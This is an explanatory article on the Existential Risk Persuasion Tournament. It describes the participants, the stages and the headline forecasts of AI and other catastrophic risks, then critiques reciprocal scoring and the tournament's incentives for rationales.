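# The Reasons Forecasters Gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and How Well They Have Held Up

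## What was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and what did participants write?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting exercise that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In a forecasting tournament, people assign probabilities to future events, and the organisers score those probabilities once the outcomes are known. XPT participants forecast the risks from threats that could kill a large part of humanity, including artificial intelligence, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and the main questions ran to 2100. Participants also had to write out the reasons for their forecasts and try to persuade other participants.

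The institute is a research group led by Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, together with Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who had earlier identified "superforecasters" in tournaments funded by the US government. Karger described how the project began in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He and Tetlock applied for a grant in the summer of 2021. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, and many people were citing its table of probabilities for each major risk, although the estimates were Ord's alone. The COVID-19 pandemic had begun at about the same time, and some people claimed to have predicted it. Karger and Tetlock could not find a survey that had asked a large group the same carefully worded questions about several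 such risks.

They had scientific reasons too. Most of what researchers know about good forecasting comes from questions where the right answer lies between 20% and 80%, and nobody had established how to get sensible numbers for very unlikely or very distant events. Karger says Tetlock's earlier tournaments also did not assess the quality of the explanations behind the forecasts. He thinks that quality affects whether anyone uses the forecasts. US intelligence agencies tried crowd forecasting but largely left it out of their reporting, partly because decision-makers wanted to see the reasoning and would not act on a number alone.

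### Who took part

The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. These figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 working paper, and Bridget Williams, who wrote one of the institute's follow-up posts, gives the same split. Two other institute posts, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and one on AI risk, mistakenly reverse the two numbers.

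The superforecasters earned that name by forecasting accurately, over a year or two, on questions such as who would win a foreign election or where the price of gold would go. The experts had published on a particular risk or worked on it in industry. They specialized in AI, biological risk, nuclear weapons or climate, or studied existential risk in general. Some groups were small, and Karger says there were about ten nuclear specialists. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third resolved their disagreements.

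The experts were volunteers, and the working paper explicitly makes no claim that they represent their fields. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* picked out two figures from the paper that show why this disclaimer is needed. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was also higher among the experts, at 51% compared with 19%. The XPT's expert forecasts therefore come from people who chose to spend months debating existential risk, and people who make that choice may well give higher estimates of the danger.

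The institute also surveyed college graduates, mostly from the United States and Britain, on some of the same questions. These graduates did not take part in the tournament and gave no reasons for their answers.

### The four stages

In the first stage, participants worked alone. They submitted forecasts and wrote rationales, meaning the reasons for their forecasts, before they could see what anyone else had said. The text from this stage is the XPT's closest record of what each person thought before other participants could influence them.

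The organisers then put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with other experts. The expert teams mixed fields, so a machine-learning researcher could be discussing AI with specialists in pandemics and nuclear war. Members argued in written comment threads and revised their forecasts and their reasons.

In the third stage, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts. The combined teams debated the questions again, and then their members resubmitted individual forecasts (Clancy 2024, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*). This was the first time superforecasters and experts had to answer each other directly. In the last stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and discussion, and members could update once more. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT,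 so participants wrote about AI before the public had used chatbots widely.

The organisers promised prize money for persuasive rationales and for accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024 and 2030. For questions that resolve too far in the future to score directly, they used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting other forecasters' answers. Clancy reports that a typical participant spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

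### What they wrote, and how much of it is public

The organisers asked for explanations at every stage, so participants wrote a lot. Karger puts the total at more than five million words, or roughly 30,000 per participant. That total includes two kinds of document that need to be considered separately.

Participants explained their own forecasts in individual rationales, and teams wrote joint summaries, which the organisers called wikis. According to Williams, the organisers asked each team to combine its members' rationales into a summary that gave the strongest argument for the team's median forecast, then the arguments for any lower and higher forecasts that the team found plausible, and then the main points of disagreement and uncertainty.

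In one of the less alarming questions she describes, participants estimated the probability that humans would have a colony beyond Earth capable of sustaining life by 2100. The median estimate was 12.5% among experts and 3% among superforecasters. In support of low estimates, forecasters wrote that no government or company had much reason to pay for a colony, and that people had struggled to settle even Antarctica. In support of higher estimates, some thought that the wishes of a few billionaires might be enough, and others that rapid technical progress would remove the obstacles. Her account gives these arguments, but it is much harder to learn from it who held them, or whether the superforecasters' median was 3% because of the Antarctica comparison.

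The same difficulty affects the text on AI, because the institute's published accounts of the arguments rely on the team summaries. Williams says her accounts come from the wikis and are neither an exhaustive review of opinion nor a consensus. Each wiki had to argue for both high and low forecasts, so an argument's appearance in one is weak evidence of how many members believed it. If a mixed team wrote the wiki, the argument could have come from either camp.

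Most of the underlying text has not been published. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that research assistants and analysts read what participants had written about AI, which he put at a million words, and summarised the main patterns. He warned that the result was "filtered through our understanding of what was happening" and said that the institute was not releasing the raw text. The working paper has about 800 pages and 2,000 footnotes. Even if every page held 400 words of direct quotation, which is far more than the paper contains, that would be about 6% of what participants wrote. Any judgement about the quality of the reasoning, favourable or not, has to allow for this, because outsiders can assess only the arguments that analysts chose to pass on and what participants remember of their own teams.

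### What the questions asked

All participants forecast the large risks themselves, usually for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost. They could answer more, and some answered all 45. Clancy counts 59 questions in total. The Forecasting Research Institute later counted 172 in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, presumably because it treated each date as a separate question. Of those 172, 38 had known outcomes when the institute published its first accuracy results, and the next batch is due in 2030.

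In practice, a question is short-run if it resolves soon enough for someone to score the forecast. In its announcement, the institute treats 2024 as the short run, 2030 as the medium run and 2050 as the longer run. The tournament used the name "shorter-run questions" more loosely. The 45 included some about the future of democracy, and one on what share of the world's people would live under autocracy in 2050 and 2100. The distinction matters because superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years. Forecasts made in 2022 for 2100 were 78 years ahead, and nobody in either group had a track record with forecasts that long.

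The tournament centred on two strictly defined outcomes. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which at today's population is over 800 million people. Extinction meant that humanity had died out or fewer than 5,000 people were left. Karger says the team spent around six months on wording, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from an annoyance to human extinction, and forecasts of such different things cannot be compared. Neither definition covers AI systems taking control of the world from people but leaving them alive, though many who worry about AI would call that an existential disaster.

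### The headline forecasts

These were the medians for 2100 at the end of the tournament:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Which experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | all fields | 9% |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | all fields | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | AI experts | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | AI experts | 0.38% |

As the third column shows, the 20% and 6% are medians across every expert in the tournament, whatever they studied, while the 12% and 3% come from the AI experts alone. Because the groups differ, the figures don't show that experts attributed exactly half of the extinction risk to AI. Later in the same interview Karger, one of the organisers, speaking from memory, gives 6% and 1% as the forecasts for extinction from AI, but those are the figures for all causes.

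The size of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. The experts' estimate was a little over twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe from any cause, and about eight times as high for extinction caused by AI. In percentage points, however, the groups look much further apart on AI catastrophe, where the gap was ten points, than on AI extinction, where it was under three.

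The AI experts and the superforecasters seem to have disagreed mostly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity, and to have been fairly close on how likely such a catastrophe was to lead to extinction. In the table, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction is a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' is about a fifth of theirs. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other.

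Experts and superforecasters gave almost identical estimates, around 0.004%, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as an asteroid strike. Karger had wondered beforehand whether experts would be more pessimistic about everything, and this result showed that they were not. This risk has the best historical record, and the groups disagreed about risks with little or no record.

The absolute size of these numbers deserves less trust than the comparison between groups. Karger says researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, answers were about six orders of magnitude lower if people were asked for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, thought tournament participants would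 be less easily swayed, since most experts arrived with settled views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That is a plausible guess, but even a much weaker effect would be larger than the difference between 3% and 0.38%.

The organisers had hoped for more agreement than the table shows. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explained that the plan was to bring together subject experts and skilled forecasters and pay them for accuracy, which should have led them to converge. But the medians barely moved, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially shifted the other's views. The institute's announcement adds that this was true even among the most active participants.

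## How does reciprocal scoring reward forecasts that cannot yet be checked?

Forecasting tournaments usually pay people according to a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 30% chance of rain scores 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry.

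Aldous (2019) gives a short calculation showing why forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. The first term comes from the randomness of the event, and the forecaster can't change it. The second term is zero only when q equals p. Someone who believes 30% therefore expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 30% and 0.25 for reporting 50%.

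Scoring a forecast against the outcome only works if there is one. A question about 2100 won't have an outcome in time for the organisers to pay anybody, and if humanity does go extinct, nobody who predicted it can be paid. Astral Codex Ten raised this as a possible reason for forecasters to give numbers that are too low. Questions about policies that a government never adopted have a similar problem, because their outcomes never arrive.

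### The 2021 proposal

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed paying forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. The organisers recruit people with strong track records, split them into two teams that can't communicate, and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. A forecaster who submits f when the other team's median is m is paid A − B(f − m)², where A and B are sums of money that the organisers choose, so closer predictions earn more. The organisers can pay as soon as both teams have finished, even if the question is about the next century.

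The organisers then treat f as an estimate of the true answer, although they paid for it as a guess about what the other team would conclude. The argument is that each forecaster knows the other team is full of careful people trying to be accurate, so the best guess about their conclusion is whatever the forecaster would conclude after careful research, and that the other team reasons the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as the Schelling point, meaning the answer people choose when they have to match each other without talking.

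But people can also match each other on a wrong answer. Suppose everyone expects the other team's median for extinction caused by AI to be 5%. Each person earns the most by submitting 5%, so both medians are 5% and everyone collects the full prize. If everyone expects 0.1%, the same thing happens at 0.1%. The organisers see perfect agreement either way, and they can't tell from the payments which number is closer to the truth.

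Karger and colleagues acknowledge that reciprocal scoring can have more than one equilibrium. In their example, three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if they all give the same answer. Whichever answer they agree on, nobody can gain by changing theirs alone, so agreeing on any of the three is an equilibrium.

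Adding some assumptions removes the two bad equilibria. Anna always does the serious work, and Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster does. The prize is large enough to justify the effort, and everyone believes that people who do the serious work will reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by answering 500 million. According to the paper, the result holds even with a million other forecasters.

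However, this argument depends on the all-or-nothing prize. Under the rule that the authors recommend for real tournaments, forecasters have to match the other team's median, and one conscientious person can't move the median of a team of twelve. If Anna's eleven teammates all answer 0, the median is 0 whatever she submits, and the other team does best by answering 0 too. To prevent this, a large part of each team would have to behave like Anna. The assumption that careful people reach the same answer is also hard to accept for AI risk, since the XPT's experts and superforecasters spent four months on the question and still disagreed.

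The authors also give a more general model, in which forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. Each forecaster pays a cost C(e) for effort e and receives a noisy signal of the true value θ, which becomes more precise with more effort. The forecaster's utility is

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e),

where f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about being right, and π is the size of the prize. The best forecast is a weighted average of the forecaster's estimate of the truth and their expectation of what others will say, with weights in proportion to α and π. The model assumes that everyone's signals are unbiased, so a forecaster's own signal is the best guess of both quantities, and they report it honestly. A bigger prize also makes more effort worthwhile.

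The conclusion depends heavily on the signals being unbiased. If all the forecasters have read the same misleading reports, they will all report the same wrong number and lose none of the prize. The formula also implies that bigger prizes encourage conformity. If π is nine times α, a forecaster who suspects that the others are wrong will still report a number nine-tenths of the way from their own estimate to the one they expect from the others.

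### The randomised experiment

In June 2021 the researchers tested reciprocal scoring on questions that would soon have answers. They recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, and randomly assigned them to three groups. Participants answered ten questions about 30 June, including the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. After the researchers removed people who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers, 1,284 participants remained. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions separately.

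| Group | People | What decided who won a $100 prize | Median error, best guess only | Median error, full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | a random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Ordinary scoring | 423 | closeness to the real outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | closeness to the superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | closeness to the real outcome | −0.87 | −0.82 |

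Errors are in standard deviations relative to the control group's average, so more negative numbers mean better forecasts. On the main measure, which uses each person's best guess, forecasts were almost equally accurate under ordinary and reciprocal scoring (p = 0.40), and both sets were more accurate than the control group's. Participants also put about the same effort into the survey under either rule, with a median time of 41 minutes under ordinary scoring and 44 under reciprocal scoring, compared with 37 in the control group.

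Ordinary scoring did better on the second measure (p = 0.03), which uses the full range of each forecast from the 5th to the 95th percentile. But this measure rewards ranges that are too narrow. It adds up the squared distance between each percentile and the real outcome, so it penalizes an honest 5th percentile for being well below the likely result. A forecaster could improve their expected score by giving the same number for all five percentiles. Judging by the median answers, the ordinary-scoring group gave narrower ranges than the reciprocal group on eight of the ten questions and equal ones on the other two, so its advantage may not reflect better knowledge.

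A more serious limitation is that participants predicted the superforecasters' forecasts, but the superforecasters did not predict theirs, and the superforecasters' own prizes depended on real outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of methods of this kind, says the setup is much closer to proxy scoring, in which organisers grade people against a trusted stand-in for the truth. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether two groups paid only to match each other would settle on a convenient wrong number. The researchers also told the reciprocal group that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible, which, under the theory, forecasters are supposed to work out for themselves.

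The prizes were also small. There were five prizes of $100 for more than 420 people, an average of about $1.20 per person. Paying only the top few can also undermine a proper scoring rule. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) explains that winner-take-all contests can encourage people to take big risks instead of reporting what they believe. Both scored groups faced this problem, so it doesn't obviously favour either, but it means the ordinary-scoring group wasn't a clean test of proper scoring.

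### The COVID-19 policy tournament

The second study did have two teams predict each other's forecasts. In the summer of 2020, the teams, each with about a dozen accomplished forecasters, estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. They then made new estimates for each of eleven policies and two bundles of policies, assuming the United States adopted it immediately. The difference from the original estimate was the expected effect of that policy or bundle. The tournament lasted two weeks, and forecasters worked alone for the first four days. Their accuracy bonuses depended on how close they came to the other team's medians.

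The teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Taken together, the forecasters expected the largest benefit from a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would prevent over 40,000 deaths in 2020. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to do almost nothing that year. Karger and colleagues find some agreement between the rankings and later research, which also found that banning large gatherings was among the less effective measures. But the forecasters rated the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the order in their study was stricter than most American orders.

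Agreement between the teams is weak evidence of accuracy, because both could consult the same published models. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about agreement with research. Its author quickly settled on a best paper on COVID-19 policies, and thought forecasters could easily have done the same and copied its findings.

The forecasts of total deaths are easier to check, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the median forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. These errors show that experienced forecasters can share a large error, which this prize rule does not penalize. They don't show that reciprocal scoring made the forecasts worse, because the study had no group working under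 ordinary scoring.

After the tournament, 19 of the forecasters completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported their true beliefs. Seven said they sometimes hadn't, but put the average difference at only 15%. Some had suspected the other team of bias, and some thought they had information it lacked. Seven had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong.

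### How the XPT changed the method

In the 2021 design, each forecaster gave a single answer that served as both a forecast and a prediction of other people's answers. The XPT separated the two. According to Clancy, participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had described this approach a few months before the tournament and called it "shadowing". When organisers ask a question that they can't score for years, they also ask forecasters to predict other people's answers, which they can score almost immediately.

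Under the 2021 rule, the payment depends on the forecast itself. In the XPT, participants earned money for predicting others' forecasts, and their own forecasts of extinction by 2100 did not affect those earnings. The Forecasting Research Institute said it was testing whether skill at predicting others' forecasts and the persuasiveness of rationales were early signs of who would be reliable in the long run. Participants therefore could not be paid for the accuracy of the answers behind the 3% and 0.38% forecasts for extinction caused by AI.

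Asking for the two forecasts separately lets someone who thinks everyone else is wrong give their own view and still predict what the others will say, whereas the COVID-19 forecasters had to choose. But the payment no longer gives people a direct reason to make their own forecast accurate. The scores can only help identify people whose forecasts might deserve more weight, on the theory that predicting others well requires understanding their arguments. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) include measures like this among five types that organisers can use to find skilled forecasters when outcomes are years away. In the XPT, the people who did best on this measure tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk.

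The equilibrium argument also doesn't carry over to predictions about experts, because a superforecaster can correctly predict that AI experts will say 3% while thinking 3% is far too high. Predicting superforecasters' answers might be a reasonable substitute for predicting the truth, given their record of accuracy. Predicting experts' answers in the XPT is closer to a method that Karger and colleagues attribute to Scoblic and others, who identified four schools of thought on China and proposed that forecasters predict what each school would say. The aim is for forecasters to understand each position before combining them into their own view.

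### What a wrong prediction costs

The institute did not say in its announcement how the organisers measured the error in these predictions, and the choice of measure matters a lot for very small probabilities. Karger and colleagues warned in their 2022 report that a tournament on existential risk needs scoring rules that reward fine distinctions between very unlikely events.

Suppose a participant predicts that the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI will be 5%, about thirteen times the actual median of 0.38%. The error is 0.0462, and its square is about 0.0021. If the prize fell in proportion to the squared error, from $100 for a perfect prediction to nothing for an error of 1, this mistake would cost the participant about 21 cents.

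Another measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the prediction and the median, which depends on how many times too high or too low the prediction is. For the same mistake, it is the natural logarithm of 5/0.38, or about 2.6. The table compares the two measures on this mistake and two others.

| Prediction | Actual median | Squared error | Log ratio (ignoring sign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.38% | 0.0021 | 2.6 |
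| 45.4% | 50% | 0.0021 | 0.1 |
| 0.00001% | 0.38% | 0.00001 | 10.5 |

The first two mistakes are equally bad under squared error, although most people would call the second a near miss. A prediction of one in ten million looks almost perfect under squared error but is by far the worst of the three under the log ratio.

The best prediction also depends on the scoring rule. A participant who thinks the median is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should predict the average, about 5%, to minimise the expected squared error, but 1% to minimise the expected square of the log ratio. Logarithmic rules have problems too, because they give a prediction of zero an infinite penalty and penalise confusing 0.0001% with 0.001% as much as confusing 1% with 10%.

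Waiting for the real outcome wouldn't help much either. If the true chance of extinction is 0.38%, Aldous's formula gives an expected Brier score of about 0.004 for a forecaster who says 0.38% and 0.006 for one who says 5%. The result of any single question could not reliably show which of them was more accurate.

### Objections and replies

Karger and colleagues discuss several ways reciprocal scoring could go wrong. For example, forecasters who think the other team is too optimistic can earn more by copying its optimism. They reply that copying stops being a good strategy when everyone has a strong record, and that superforecasters have been well calibrated on many kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten adds that the forecasters also need to know that the others have strong records, since good forecasters who expect bad answers will predict bad answers. The reply is reasonable for elections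 and economic growth, but much weaker for forecasts about 2100, for which no such record exists.

Forecasters also have a reason to ignore useful information if they think the other team won't have it. Karger and colleagues' solution is to use large teams. If each person has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that nobody on a team of fifty finds it is only 0.5%. But the prize depends on the team's median, so a person who found the fact would have to convince many of their teammates, and participants in the XPT rarely convinced anyone. An AI researcher with unusual technical knowledge would therefore have had good reason to leave it out when predicting the superforecasters. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* classifies reciprocal scoring as an "output agreement" method, meaning one that rewards people for giving matching answers. These methods all share this problem.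 Karger and colleagues cite a theoretical result that they elicit common knowledge, which leaves out whatever only a few people know.

Forecasters may also save themselves work by settling on an obvious number, such as a round figure or a well-known published estimate, and friends on different teams could agree on an answer. To discourage laziness, the paper recommends choosing people who care about their reputations, requiring them to contribute to team discussions, and having judges rate their rationales. It also recommends keeping team membership anonymous and using more than two teams to limit collusion. These measures would make collusion harder and encourage people to do the research, but people who do the research can still all end up at the same published estimate.

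The hardest objection to answer is that the test questions were very different from questions about existential risk. Participants in the 2021 experiment could look up recent oil prices or case counts, and their questions resolved in less than a month. Forecasters have no comparable data on extinction caused by AI. In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues accept that predictions of other people's forecasts are "imperfect proxies" for accuracy. They say researchers should trust these predictions only where they reduce noise or bias, or help predict checkable outcomes. The XPT's shorter-run questions allow for some of these checks.

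Such checks could show that people who predict others well also forecast events well. They would still provide little evidence about which extinction forecast was right, especially since the Forecasting Research Institute later found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. Even the outcome in 2100 may not show which forecast was right, because someone who gives extinction a 3% chance and someone who gives it 0.38% both expect humanity to survive.

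## Did the tournament's incentives reward good reasoning?

The tournament's incentives rewarded good reasoning only indirectly, and least on questions about 2100. Participants could earn money by forecasting events accurately, predicting other people's forecasts, and writing persuasive rationales. They could do each of these well with poor reasoning.

### What the organisers paid for

In *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the sign-up form that used the XPT's earlier name, the organisers told applicants that they would compete on both accuracy and the persuasiveness of their rationales. They advertised payments of $2,000 to $10,000 per person, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours of work a week over 12 to 16 weeks. At the minimum hours, $2,000 comes to $42–56 an hour, so people had a reason to stay even if they expected no reward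 for performance. One participant, commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, listed the money among their reasons for continuing, as a reward "for good performance and for just keeping at it".

The organisers rewarded forecasts for dates up to 2030 according to real outcomes and, as the Forecasting Research Institute explains, used reciprocal scoring for later dates. But even outcomes up to 2030 will hardly separate the two groups on the largest risks. The AI experts' median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.02%, 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%. If humanity survives, those forecasts will get Brier scores of 0.00000004 and 0.000000000001. The accuracy prizes can make a noticeable difference only on less extreme questions, such as the cost of the largest AI training run.

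The institute's announcement describes bonuses for rationales, paid to participants who both wrote persuasively and accurately predicted other people's forecasts. It doesn't give the size of the bonuses or explain how the organisers judged persuasiveness. Requiring both skills makes some sense, because a fluent writer may not understand the other side, and someone who understands both sides may not write anything useful. But a participant could meet both conditions with a mistaken argument, as long as many people found it convincing.

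The method of judging would also have mattered a lot. If participants had voted for the best rationales, they might have chosen the ones they already agreed with, and superforecasters outnumbered AI experts 88 to 29 on the AI extinction question. If the organisers had looked for changes in readers' forecasts, they would have found very few.

### What a writer could gain from a careful rationale

Suppose an AI expert has a good technical argument that extinction is much more likely than superforecasters think. Writing it out clearly might expose a mistake and improve her own forecasts, but private notes would give her most of that benefit. Sharing it could improve her reciprocal score only if it moved the superforecasters' median closer to the number she had predicted. Even a very persuasive rationale would have little effect on that median, because it came from superforecasters on all the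 teams and she was debating with only one combined team.

She would gain more by studying the superforecasters' reasons. If she learned that they distrusted predictions of advanced AI because earlier ones had failed, she could make a better guess at their numbers. The best argument that reciprocal scoring rewards reasoning is that it gives people a reason to understand views they reject. However, she could also do well by copying, because participants saw the other teams' forecasts in the last stage and could predict that a group would say 0.4% without knowing why.

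A clear rationale takes time to write and mostly benefits its readers. Another participant who commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement said that making notes legible took effort and that many of the notes they read seemed hastily written. This is one person's recollection, but it is what we would expect if most participants didn't think a better rationale would earn them more.

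The organisers hoped that reciprocal scoring would also make people more careful about distant questions. In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that forecasters make bolder, more theory-driven predictions when feedback is years away. They expected forecasters to be more cautious when predicting each other's answers, because the forecasters would learn their scores almost immediately. In the XPT, though, only guesses about other people got this quick feedback, so it gave nobody a reason to be careful with their own forecast for 2100.

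### The 2022 proposal for scoring explanations

In the same report, Karger and colleagues propose a more direct way to reward good explanations, which is to score each one by how much it improves its readers' forecasts. Their reason is that accuracy doesn't always reflect understanding, since a forecaster can be right by luck with a bad theory, or wrong about the outcome after correctly identifying the main causes.

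Each reader gives a probability p, reads the rationale, and changes the forecast by Δ, which is negative if the forecast goes down. Once the outcome y is known (1 or 0), the rationale's score is the average across readers of

(p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)².

A rationale's score is each reader's Brier score before reading it minus their Brier score afterwards. If a rationale moves someone from 20% to 50% and the event happens, it scores 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39. If the event doesn't happen, it scores 0.04 − 0.25 = −0.21. Persuading readers of something false therefore scores worse than persuading nobody.

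Any single result depends partly on luck, but the luck cancels out on average. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² − (p + Δ − q)²,

which is positive whenever the rationale leaves the reader closer to q than before. The proposal also gives readers a stake in judging arguments well. They lose accuracy if they dismiss an explanation that would have helped them, and also if they accept one that misleads them.

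Scoring rationales by how far they move readers' forecasts in the right direction is better than scoring persuasiveness alone, but it measures how useful an explanation is, not whether it is sound. A rationale based on a misread graph earns full marks if it happens to push readers the right way. An excellent rationale earns nothing if its readers already agree or refuse to change their minds. The score also works only if the organisers can tell which rationale caused a change. XPT participants read long comment threads and team summaries, so it would often have been impossible to tell which argument moved someone.

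Very small probabilities are a problem here, as they are in reciprocal scoring. If the true chance of extinction caused by AI is 3%, an excellent rationale that moves a superforecaster from 0.38% to 3% improves the expected Brier score by only about 0.0007. Moving someone from 20% to a correct 50% improves it by 0.09, or about 130 times as much. The report also allows for logarithmic scores, under which the expected improvements would be about 0.036 and 0.22, a ratio of about six.

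According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the XPT was meant to encourage rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For questions that have resolved, the organisers could in principle calculate how much a rationale did this. They can't do so for questions about 2100, because the outcomes aren't known yet. The announced bonus scheme instead relied on the writer's skill at predicting other participants' forecasts, which doesn't show whether the writer's argument improved anyone's forecast.

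Karger and colleagues also suggested a second round of persuasion after questions resolve, in which each team explains its own successes and failures and the other team's. Forecasters would have to say whether events unfolded as they had expected, which would help reveal who was right for the wrong reasons. People are good at explaining things in hindsight, so the organisers would need to compare the new explanations with the original rationales.

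Another of their measures would reward people for finding evidence that ought to change minds. Forecasters estimate the probability of a distant outcome twice, once assuming some earlier event happens and once assuming it doesn't. The "evidence ratio" is the difference between the two average forecasts, divided by the typical spread of opinion within each case (plus a small constant). Suppose the average forecast of AI catastrophe is 10% if AI systems pass some test by 2030 and 4% if they fail it, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points in both cases. The ratio is then about 2, whereas it would be close to zero if the earlier event were a baseball result.

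A high ratio means that people expect the event to change their forecasts and largely agree on where those forecasts would end up, though they may be wrong to react that way. Still, a prize for finding such questions would have given participants a reason to look for the source of their disagreement. The main tournament had no conditional questions about AI extinction, and the organisers asked some only in the postmortem survey, after the debate was over.

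### Who scored well

Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other participants' forecasts. Within both groups, the people with higher reciprocal scores also tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the median forecasts on AI from the top fifth of scorers with the medians for each whole group, which include the top fifth:

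| Outcome caused by AI | Top-fifth superforecasters | All superforecasters | Top-fifth AI experts | All AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.46% | 0.73% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 1.82% | 2.13% | 3% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.002% | 0.03% | 0.08% | 1.1% |
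| Extinction by 2100 | 0.088% | 0.38% | 0.24% | 3% |

The difference between the top scorers and their group as a whole is much larger among the experts. For extinction by 2100, the top-scoring experts' median forecast is less than a twelfth of the median for all AI experts, and lower than the median for all superforecasters. The top-scoring superforecasters' median is a little under a quarter of the median for all superforecasters.

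Giving more weight to the forecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts would change the tournament's main result. The AI experts' median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters', but among the top scorers the ratio was less than three. For AI-caused catastrophe, it fell from nearly six to less than two. Someone who trusted only the top scorers would conclude that the two groups mostly agreed, and that AI was less dangerous than either group's overall median suggests.

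But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people, so their median on each question is a single person's answer. Even if reciprocal scores had nothing to do with views on risk, the median of five randomly chosen experts would be below the group's median about half the time. The sixteen superforecasters provide slightly better evidence, and the same pattern appears across both groups as a whole, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The exact figure of 0.24% is still very uncertain.

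### Should high scorers count for more?

The case for giving more weight to forecasters who predicted others' forecasts well is that they probably understood more of the arguments and may also be better at forecasting events. The Forecasting Research Institute reports some evidence that people with higher reciprocal scores, which measure this skill, are more accurate on short-range questions. It doesn't know whether the same is true of long-range questions, and leaves readers to decide how much weight to give these forecasters' lower forecasts.

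The institute also gives a reason for doubt. The superforecasters' lead came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters belong to a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may simply have known what their friends and colleagues would say.

Familiarity doesn't fully explain this, because experts were no better than superforecasters at predicting experts' forecasts. One possible reason is that the experts came from different fields, and an AI researcher may know very little about what a climate scientist thinks. Another is that superforecasters are better at this kind of prediction, which made up for their knowing fewer experts.

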